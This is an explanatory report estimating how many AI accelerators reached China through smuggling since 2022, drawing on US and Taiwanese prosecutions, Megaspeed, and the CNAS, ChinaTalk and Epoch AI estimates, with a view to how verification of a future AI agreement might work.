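# How many AI chips could a state obtain in secret? Smuggling, second-hand supply and the effect of verification

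## What is a smuggled AI chip, and why would a secret program need one?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run artificial-intelligence models. The best known are the A100, H100 and B200, designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the strongest accelerators to China, but large numbers have reached the country anyway. A smuggled AI chip is a genuine product, usually sold lawfully to its first buyer, that someone then moved to another buyer or country without the licence US law required. Officials call this diversion.

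The same trade would matter if governments worried about advanced AI signed an agreement to limit its development. A state could sign and then run a secret project, which would need accelerators that inspectors had no record of. No such agreement exists, so there is no record of a state cheating on one. The trade into China since 2022 is the nearest substitute, and it gives at least a starting point for estimating how many chips a determined government could collect.

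### What an accelerator does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to improve the model's outputs, and inference is running the finished model. Both consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. The multiplications are largely independent of one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do far more of them at once than an ordinary processor can.

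Even so, a single chip is far too slow to train a large model. A hypothetical training run that keeps 10,000 H100s busy for three months would take 2,500 years on one H100. Developers therefore spread a run over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast links. According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the computing power used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Running models also takes a lot of computing power, and may account for up to two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, so a secret program that only wanted to use a model at scale would still need many chips.

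AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by a research group that tracks the world's AI hardware, converts chips by the number of 8-bit operations they can perform per second. In one of its cases, 400 A100s count as 126 H100e, or about 0.3 H100e each. Its larger cases, which mix B200s with other chips, imply roughly 2.5 H100e per B200 if the other chips were H100-class.

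H100e doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so it can mislead. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, has a low H100e value but fast memory, which helps with inference. Epoch AI estimates that China legally imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to around 220,000 H100e, or about $80,000 per H100e. Chinese buyers reportedly ordered the H200, which has the same processing speed as an H100 and better memory, at about $27,000 each. Part of that gap must exist because buyers had no better options when they bought the H20, but H100e is clearly a poor guide to what such a chip is worth to someone who wants to run models but not train them.

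Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies together held just over 5% at the end of 2025, or a little over one million H100e, not counting smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

### From the foundry to the data center

Nvidia owns no factory and sends its chip designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips for others). TSMC has almost 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity by IFP's count. It makes the processor and joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mainly supplied by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Very few companies handle the product up to this point.

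*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips then reach customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy finished machines containing the chips from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Others buy through distributors, of which only a few matter, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely sell to the final customer and usually work through resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. It is often a reseller that delivers the server to a data center, or claims to have done so.

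When Nvidia sells a chip directly, it knows the customer and probably the building, but once the chip is resold, it depends on what other people tell it. US law does little to make it investigate further. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the goods. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, narrows this protection somewhat. Exporters must make inquiries when they see suspicious signs in a transaction, which BIS calls red flags, and may not deliberately avoid information. The foreign reseller is also liable, because US rules still apply to the goods after they leave the country. BIS can fine a foreign firm on its own authority, but tracing the chips through that firm's books may be impractical without help from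 the local government.

BIS has no better information. Avellar and Grunewald point out that its licence applications and export filings record how many chips went to a customer over time, but not how many are still there. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. A chip that reached its declared data center can later leave without any official record changing.

### The rules since 2022

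Whether a chip counts as smuggled depends on the date and the model, because the US government has changed its export-control thresholds several times, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed new chips to fall just below them.

- October 2022: BIS released the first broad controls on advanced accelerators and the computers that contain them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the follow-up rule, gives the aim as limiting China's military modernisation and surveillance. The controls covered the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips, as Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts.
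- October 2023: BIS tightened the rule because, as CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* explains, the first version still let China buy chips that could train models almost as well as the best. The new test looked at a chip's total processing performance (TPP: its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and at how densely the chip packs that performance. The A800 and H800 failed it. BIS also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, with a presumption of approval for most buyers there and a presumption of denial for companies with a Chinese parent. Nvidia then designed the H20.
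- April 2025: The US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well. In July, according to Caixin Global (2025), Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that deliveries would resume, and in August BIS approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself.
- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announced on 8 December that the United States would allow sales of the much stronger H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. An H100 has about 16,000 TPP, so the ceiling sits at about 1.3 H100e, far below a B200. Total shipments of a model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American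 customers received for use at home, and an independent US laboratory has to test the chips. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial.

By December 2026 the US had approved large sales of AI chips to China, but few were arriving legally. BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips, according to House committee records summarised in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Chinese government did not let the first H200s in until August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. In November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without saying why or for how long.

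Congress may close the channel by law. Maggie Eastland reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package. One would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation that includes the B200, for at least 18 months. Another would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Neither chamber had yet passed the final package.

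### What smuggling is not

Legal purchase is the easiest route to confuse with smuggling, because the hardware is identical. Two H200s in neighbouring racks in Shenzhen may differ only in whether they left the United States with a licence. Chinese law does not help to tell them apart, because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes. An open grey market therefore exists there, and its buyers may have broken no local law.

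A Chinese company can rent computing power without moving any chips, by sending its work over the internet to a data center in, say, Malaysia and getting the results back. US rules generally permitted this until November 2026, and Epoch AI leaves such computing out of its smuggling estimate. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule that changed this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is about 750 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. It also adds licence requirements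 for five countries with a high risk of diversion, four of them in Southeast Asia.

Renting chips is risky for a covert program because the data center's owner can see how much capacity the customer is using and can switch it off. A front company might hide the customer's name for a while, but the state would still be running a secret project on foreign-owned machines.

Chips made in China need no smuggler and, in principle, no foreign seller. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI. China still makes relatively few AI chips. IFP estimated that the January rule could allow up to a million chips into China, about four times what China could manufacture in 2026, which implies domestic output of roughly 250,000 H100e. BIS concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend accelerators in violation of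 US controls, but a Chinese-made accelerator is not a smuggled chip, even when its maker used controlled technology.

A state could also steal a finished model. The weights are a file, which a thief can copy without moving any hardware. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. A state that stole a good model would not need the chips used to train it, but it would still need accelerators to run the model and many more to train a better one.

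### The question for an agreement

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate is a poor guide to how many a cheating state could get, because it describes a trade run largely by middlemen who resell for profit, under one country's export controls, in a market where Chinese law lets people sell the goods openly. An agreement would change most of this. The state itself would be the buyer, with more money and patience than a broker and more to lose if caught. The signatories would presumably check declared chips, perhaps with the methods that Avellar and Grunewald propose for export enforcement, which they say could also help monitor future AI agreements.

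An agreement limiting AI development would also change how many smuggled chips are enough to matter. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips that China would need to come significantly closer to the American cloud companies, which is a fair test for a commercial race. But if an agreement held everyone else below some limit, a cheating state would only have to exceed that limit by enough to gain an advantage, and a few hundred thousand H100e, or conceivably far fewer, might be enough. The relevant number is therefore how many chips a government that had decided to cheat could still get under such an agreement, with inspectors checking the chips that states declared.

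## How did restricted chips reach China?

Prosecutors describe much the same route in case after case. A buyer orders servers for a company in a country where US firms can ship without a licence, and gives the seller papers naming that company as the user. The machines then travel through Taiwan or Southeast Asia and on to China. Most of the evidence comes from indictments, which contain allegations that defendants may still defeat in court. A few defendants have pleaded guilty. One of the two largest cases, involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, is still under investigation.

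### The usual route

The route works because US licence rules depend on where the chips are going. Until recently an American company needed a licence to send an H100 server to China but not to Malaysia or Singapore, as the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* explains. A buyer who named one of those countries as the destination could therefore get the server out of the United States without a licence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compares five prosecutions, with 14 defendants in total, and in the Los Angeles case the export papers appeared valid when the goods left the country.

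Sellers usually want to know who will use the chips, so the buyer has to give a plausible answer. In a case The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, prosecutors in Atlanta allege that a man claiming to act for a company in Thailand ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, for about $170 million in October 2023. They say he also signed a certification about advanced computing goods, and that he and two other men had been planning since May 2023 to send the servers on to China. All three are charged with conspiracy.

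The named company may be a shell, with little or no business of its own. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, four people used Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a real-estate transaction, as a front for buying Nvidia chips from September 2023 to November 2025. An electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied chips, which travelled through Malaysia and Thailand. Four hundred A100s went to China in the first two of four planned exports.

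A firm like that might plausibly buy a few hundred chips, but an order for tens of thousands would look very odd. The larger cases involve companies with premises, staff and a real or apparent reason to want servers.

The last step is to ship the chips from the second country to China, which investigators call transshipment. This step breaks US law, but American officials have no general power to inspect shipments in the second country. In November 2026, the United States added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. These requirements move the check back to the point of sale. They will help if the officials reviewing licences can tell real customers from false ones, and the cases below give some reason to doubt that they can. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of export document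 checks as low, because buyers can forge papers and hide who owns a company. They think such checks would work mainly against actors of low to moderate sophistication.

### Super Micro and the replica servers

The largest prosecution concerns the server builder Super Micro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

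The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives the prosecutors' account. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers in its own name. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, with chips that included H100s, H200s and B200s.

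Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers over two years. Prosecutors give a firm figure for only some of those that went to China, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about a fifth of the two-year total in roughly three weeks. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors also say "most" of the servers went to China, so its model assumes that between half and all of them did. The shipments in April and May came just after Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, and as B200s were becoming available. Either could have raised demand, though neither is an established cause.

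Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

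In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that the conspirators had filled the warehouse with replicas, which looked like Super Micro servers but didn't work, and that the real ones were already in China. One auditor was absent, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1 bought roughly 80,000 chips, enough for about 10,000 servers at the usual eight chips each. If that's right, even 2,107 real servers would have been only about a fifth of the total, and someone should have asked where the rest were. Company-1 may have claimed to be keeping them elsewhere.

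The replicas were used again when the Commerce Department planned its own inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors have a recording, dated 18 December, in which Sun and others move serial-number labels onto the replicas. Sun allegedly attended the inspection posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Both visits appear to have relied on counting boxes and reading labels, which can't establish that a box contains a working chip. Based on the case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of everyone they will meet before they arrive, check that the equipment runs, and examine labels for tampering. These steps aren't difficult, but they take time and people, and the authors consider on-site inspection too expensive to use routinely.

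Sun signed a plea agreement on 12 November 2026 and pleaded guilty to four counts. He must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large, and prosecutors say he is in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the men deceived the company, and its independent directors have opened their own investigation.

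### Lui, Hao Global and the smaller American cases

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owned Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that the servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore, and that Lui and his partners gave American manufacturers false documents about where the servers were going. The chips included A100s and H100s.

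In the best-documented transaction, which was small, Lui ordered 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million. A packing list shows them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one of his partners emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China. Prosecutors also allege that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies, which is unusual because the servers were supposed to be for someone else's data center.

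At the price of those 27 servers, $300 million would buy slightly more than 1,000 servers, or perhaps 8,500 chips at eight per server. This estimate is rough because some of the chips were A100s and the $300 million may include a markup.

The Los Angeles Times reported that Lui allegedly sold servers to the Chinese government, while the Straits Times article, which comes from Bloomberg, mentions only buyers in China. This difference matters here because a sale to the state would be closer to the supply of a secret program than anything else in the court record. The reports give no further detail about who received the machines, so little can be concluded from the alleged sale to the government.

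Lui has not been convicted of anything, and neither newspaper could identify a lawyer speaking for him at the time of his arrest.

The Hao Global case is smaller but much better supported by evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that the Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling, and that two other businessmen were in custody. Authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. According to Epoch AI, the plea deal supports a figure of 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. Prosecutors also allege that workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with the name of a nonexistent brand.

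That figure of 1,776 is the best-supported chip count among the American cases, but it is far smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 chips for Super Micro. What defendants have admitted almost certainly understates the scale of smuggling, because prosecutors charge only what they can prove and then often settle for less.

The ALX Solutions case is smaller still. Authorities in California arrested the company's two owners in 2025 on suspicion of illegally exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI counts about 1,600 chips in this case. Its database also includes larger allegations against a man named Li Ming (about 5,600 H100s) and a company named Aperia (about 10,000).

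### The Taiwan indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips, a newer relative of the B200. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. Several of the accused worked for Super Micro, and prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager based in Taiwan the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times, calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports.

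The quantity is modest: at eight chips each, 74 servers would hold about 600 chips, or around 1,500 H100e if a B300 counts for about as much as a B200. But manufacturers make and assemble much of this hardware in Taiwan, and an insider there may know which orders receive scrutiny. A foreign government has also now prosecuted diversion under its own authority. American prosecutors can charge a man in Taiwan, as they charged Chang, but they can't arrest him there.

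### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out computing power. Unlike Janford Realtor, it does operate servers, in data centers in Malaysia. Suspicion of the company rests mainly on a gap between its imports and the hardware found at its sites. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip used as AI accelerators), in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

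Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 chips as possibly diverted and estimates them at about 111,000 H100e, assuming most were B200s. It also allows that none of them may have gone to China, because there are innocent explanations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that servers often stay in boxes for weeks or months before being installed. A fast-growing cloud company could have many uninstalled servers, and an inventory taken partway through a building program could easily miss some.

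The explanation is less convincing because Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed servers during a site visit, according to Huang's testimony in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies to which Nvidia will not sell. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* dates this to June 2025.

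Two later claims go further. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren saying at the same hearing that Megaspeed's chips had reportedly turned up in data centers and at a data-center project in Shanghai. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* relays a Reuters report that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese companies. That is more than the value of everything Megaspeed was known to have imported by November 2025, so the sum would have to include other firms' purchases, later purchases or a higher price. It may also include lawful sales, since shipments to Chinese companies do not always go to China.

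The US Justice Department and Singapore are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* reports that US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. If the officials are right, the largest alleged diversion after Super Micro might have had some help from the Chinese state.

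### What Nvidia knew

Huang changed his account of smuggling in December 2026. On 1 December he answered questions from House members in private for nearly 12 hours. Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged under oath that some chips had been diverted to China, reversing his earlier denials, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer faces Congress after CEO shifts scrutiny onto him* (2026). Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

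Jensen Huang placed the blame far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had complied with US law, had never knowingly diverted its chips, and had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any.

In his more precise written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. This wording closely follows the "knowledge" test for liability after a resale. Proof that all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips were in Shanghai would not by itself make Nvidia liable. Investigators would also need to show what people at Nvidia knew, and when.

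Someone at Nvidia was worried enough about Megaspeed in June 2025 to stop selling to it. Huang says he learned of the decision only later. He also told the Senate that he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips, although he wrote in his statement that he had not believed it was doing so. Both can be true, but Nvidia has a legal duty to follow up warning signs, so it can't rely for long on the difference between suspecting diversion and believing it.

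It is also unclear who was supposed to follow them up. House members said that Huang had named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance, and that Teter told them the next day that he wasn't. Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of it (*Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say*, The Standard, 2026). These are lawmakers' summaries of private interviews, and both parties had reasons to be harsh, so the details may change once transcripts are public. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has subpoenaed the company as a witness, not a target. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has also demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told Nvidia.

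Taiwanese prosecutors allege in the Keelung indictment that the central figure in the scheme was a manager at Nvidia. The manager's guilt would not prove that Nvidia knew about the scheme, just as Liaw's guilt would not prove that Super Micro knew. But if the allegation is true, a firm's compliance department has to watch its own sales staff as well as its customers.

Nvidia has since announced a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some overseas cloud companies will also have to run an Nvidia tool that checks the identity and location of their chips. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that no single company could stop smuggling.

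### How the cases compare

| Case | Alleged scale | Who allegedly knew | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Company-1 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million sent to China | Two senior Super Micro employees, a broker, Company-1 executives | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 GPUs missing from Nvidia's catalogue | Disputed | Under investigation; the company denies wrongdoing |
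| Lui and Earthmade | Over $300 million of servers | Lui and unnamed partners | Charged |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | The company's owner | Guilty pleas by company and owner |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers, 74 of them sent to China | A Nvidia manager, Super Micro employees and others | Nine people charged |
| Atlanta | 750 servers ordered | Three men | Charged |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s in two shipments | Four people | Charged |

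The cases differ in who knew where the servers were going. Lui allegedly lied to manufacturers who did not know. In the Super Micro and Keelung cases, prosecutors accuse people inside the supply chain, and the Super Micro insiders could allegedly interfere with the company's own checks. Inside help is probably one reason Company-1 could buy so much. An unknown buyer seeking $2.5 billion of such sought-after hardware would normally have had to wait and answer questions.

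The schemes in these cases took two to three years to result in public charges. Agents arrested Lui about two years after his scheme ended in 2024. Prosecutors charged the Atlanta defendants almost three years after the plan allegedly began. Janford Realtor allegedly operated for more than two years despite its poor cover, which suggests that small buyers received little scrutiny. Company-1's orders began in 2024, and the indictment followed in March 2026, after two inspections and several holds on shipments. Schemes that investigators never found could have lasted longer.

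Prosecutors rarely disclose what first drew their attention, which makes it hard to tell which safeguards work. In the Lui case they cite bank records, emails and a packing list. Some of the suspicion about Megaspeed began with a refused inspection, and journalists later added to it. Super Micro's staff noticed that Company-1 was buying too much, but the shipments continued.

Large orders attract attention. Epoch AI quotes a report on a broker, calling himself William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless counts his 2,400 chips as diverted.

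### How much a few schemes carried

Epoch AI's list of diversion allegations for 2024 and 2025 adds up to about 282,000 H100e. Two of the twelve cases, Super Micro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up 89% of the total. The next largest, Aperia, contributes 10,000, and the smallest, a college student with six A100s, contributes 1.9.

Super Micro would account for most of the total even without Megaspeed. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips turned out to be in Malaysia, the total would fall to about 171,000 H100e, and Super Micro's share would be 82%. Halving the Super Micro figure as well, to match the low end of Epoch AI's assumption, would still leave it with 70%. Adding the 8,500 chips from the Lui case, which became public after Epoch AI published its list, would barely change the proportions.

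One firm with a believable reason to buy can evidently move more chips than dozens of small smugglers. However, the known smuggled chips are not a representative sample, because compliance teams, prosecutors and reporters notice a customer spending $2.5 billion much more easily than a student with six chips in a suitcase. Small sellers therefore probably account for a larger share of all smuggled chips than of the known ones.

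## How many chips were smuggled, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Nobody has counted the chips that reached China illegally. Three groups have estimated the number from indictments, press reports and online advertisements, and their work supports a total of several hundred thousand H100e by the end of 2025, but not a much more precise figure. The groups drew on many of the same news stories and reused one another's figures, so if Chinese dealers exaggerated their sales to reporters in 2024, all three estimates are probably too high.

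### Three estimates

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers only 2024. Its median estimate is around 140,000 smuggled chips, meaning that the true number is as likely to be higher as lower.

The evidence was thin. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, and a Chinese start-up founder guessed that China held more than 100,000 H100s. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may advertise the same chips, and a shop's stock in one month does not reliably show how much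 it sells in a year.

CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation to turn this fragmentary evidence into an estimate. The simulation picks a random value for each uncertain input, such as the size of an order, from a range the researchers consider plausible, and then calculates the total. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the spread of totals gives the interval. CNAS simulated two routes. In one, shell companies bought small quantities from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies in third countries bought large quantities and sent some of them on to China, which is roughly what investigators suspect Megaspeed of doing.

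ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology, extends the count to the end of 2025 and estimates a total of 452,000 H100e. The analyst, Aqib Zakaria, took the 140,000 chips for 2024, counted each as one H100e, and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from a similar simulation of his own.

Epoch AI gives the highest estimate, a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and at the top of the interval, most of it.

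| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | about 17,000 to 772,000 chips, as Epoch AI reports it |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

The estimates differ more on how powerful the smuggled chips were than on how many there were. Epoch AI's total of 466,000 chips is 23% higher than the other two groups' combined figure of 378,000, but 47% higher when measured in H100e. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed more H100s and fewer A100s than CNAS did, and for 2025 it assumed that about half the smuggled chips were of the B200's generation. ChinaTalk assumed more of the older chips in 2025, but for 2024 it treated every chip as H100-class, reasoning that smugglers only bother with the best. If a third of the 2024 chips were A100s, as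 CNAS assumed, they come to about 103,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's total drops to roughly 415,000 H100e.

The ChinaTalk interval also comes from a crude calculation. Its lower end is the sum of the low ends for 2024 and 2025 (17,500 + 176,000), and its upper end is the sum of the high ends (780,000 + 565,000). This would be right only if both years' errors always went in the same direction. They may often do so, since both simulations rest on similar assumptions, but the true 90% interval is probably somewhat narrower.

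Epoch AI describes this estimate as a projection made in April 2025, but that date must be wrong because the article uses the Super Micro indictment of March 2026. Before the case became public, the simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. The case led Zakaria to raise his lower bound, which increased the median to 312,000.

### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The diversion method counts chips that left the legal supply chain, and the resale method counts chips on sale inside China. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then passed on to its user, so both methods ought to give the same answer.

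The diversion method has three steps:

1. Start from the 282,000 H100e of alleged cases (about 157,000 chips). Epoch AI left out attempts that are known to have failed.
2. Discount the weak ones. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then applies a general discount for false or overstated reports, keeping a median of 80% (90% interval: 61% to 94%).
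3. Divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that investigators or journalists discover. If they have found one chip in four, the true total is four times what they found.

The result is a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

A hand calculation gets fairly close to the published figure of 530,000 H100e. The middle of the range is about 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and about 55,000 for Megaspeed, and the other ten cases add about 30,000. Keeping 80% of that sum leaves roughly 153,000, and dividing by a 25% detection rate gives about 610,000. This is higher than the published figure, so the discounts in the simulation must be somewhat harsher than these midpoints. At the same detection rate, a total of 530,000 implies that the discounted cases come to about 132,000 H100e, less than half of what prosecutors and journalists have alleged.

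The detection rate then moves the total much more than any of the discounts do:

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true (282,000 H100e) | Total after discounts (about 132,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 220,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 165,000 |

### Why nobody knows the detection rate

Epoch AI based its median detection rate of 25% largely on other crimes. It cites figures showing that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, and considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also leaves financial records. Catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier sales, as bank records and emails did in the Lui case. These are sensible reasons to assume a higher rate than for drugs, but they don't establish whether it is 15% or 50%. Tax authorities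 can estimate how much evasion they miss by auditing some taxpayers at random. As far as is publicly known, nobody inspects exported AI servers at random, so the known smuggling cases can't be compared with a random sample.

The Epoch AI page also gives two ranges for the rate. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a note has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used a range closer to the one in the note, because 24.5% is the geometric midpoint of 10% and 60% (the square root of their product), while the midpoint of 10% and 80% is about 28%. The difference hardly affects the median, but it matters at the low end, where the total could be 220,000 or 165,000 H100e.

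The estimate may also be too low, because public charges take years and Epoch AI published in April 2026, only four months after the end of the period it covers. Epoch AI acknowledges that some cases from 2025 were probably still under investigation. If investigators eventually discover a quarter of the chips smuggled that year, but only half of those discoveries were public by April, dividing the public total by 25% gives half the true number.

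According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, The Information reported in November 2026 that a network of companies in China and Singapore, linked to Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, had helped move around 240,000 H100s, H200s and some A100s into China. The chips were worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not verify the claim. The alleged total is larger than that of all 12 cases on Epoch AI's list combined. It may overlap with Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, although Epoch AI assumes that 80% of those were B200s, which don't appear in The Information's account.

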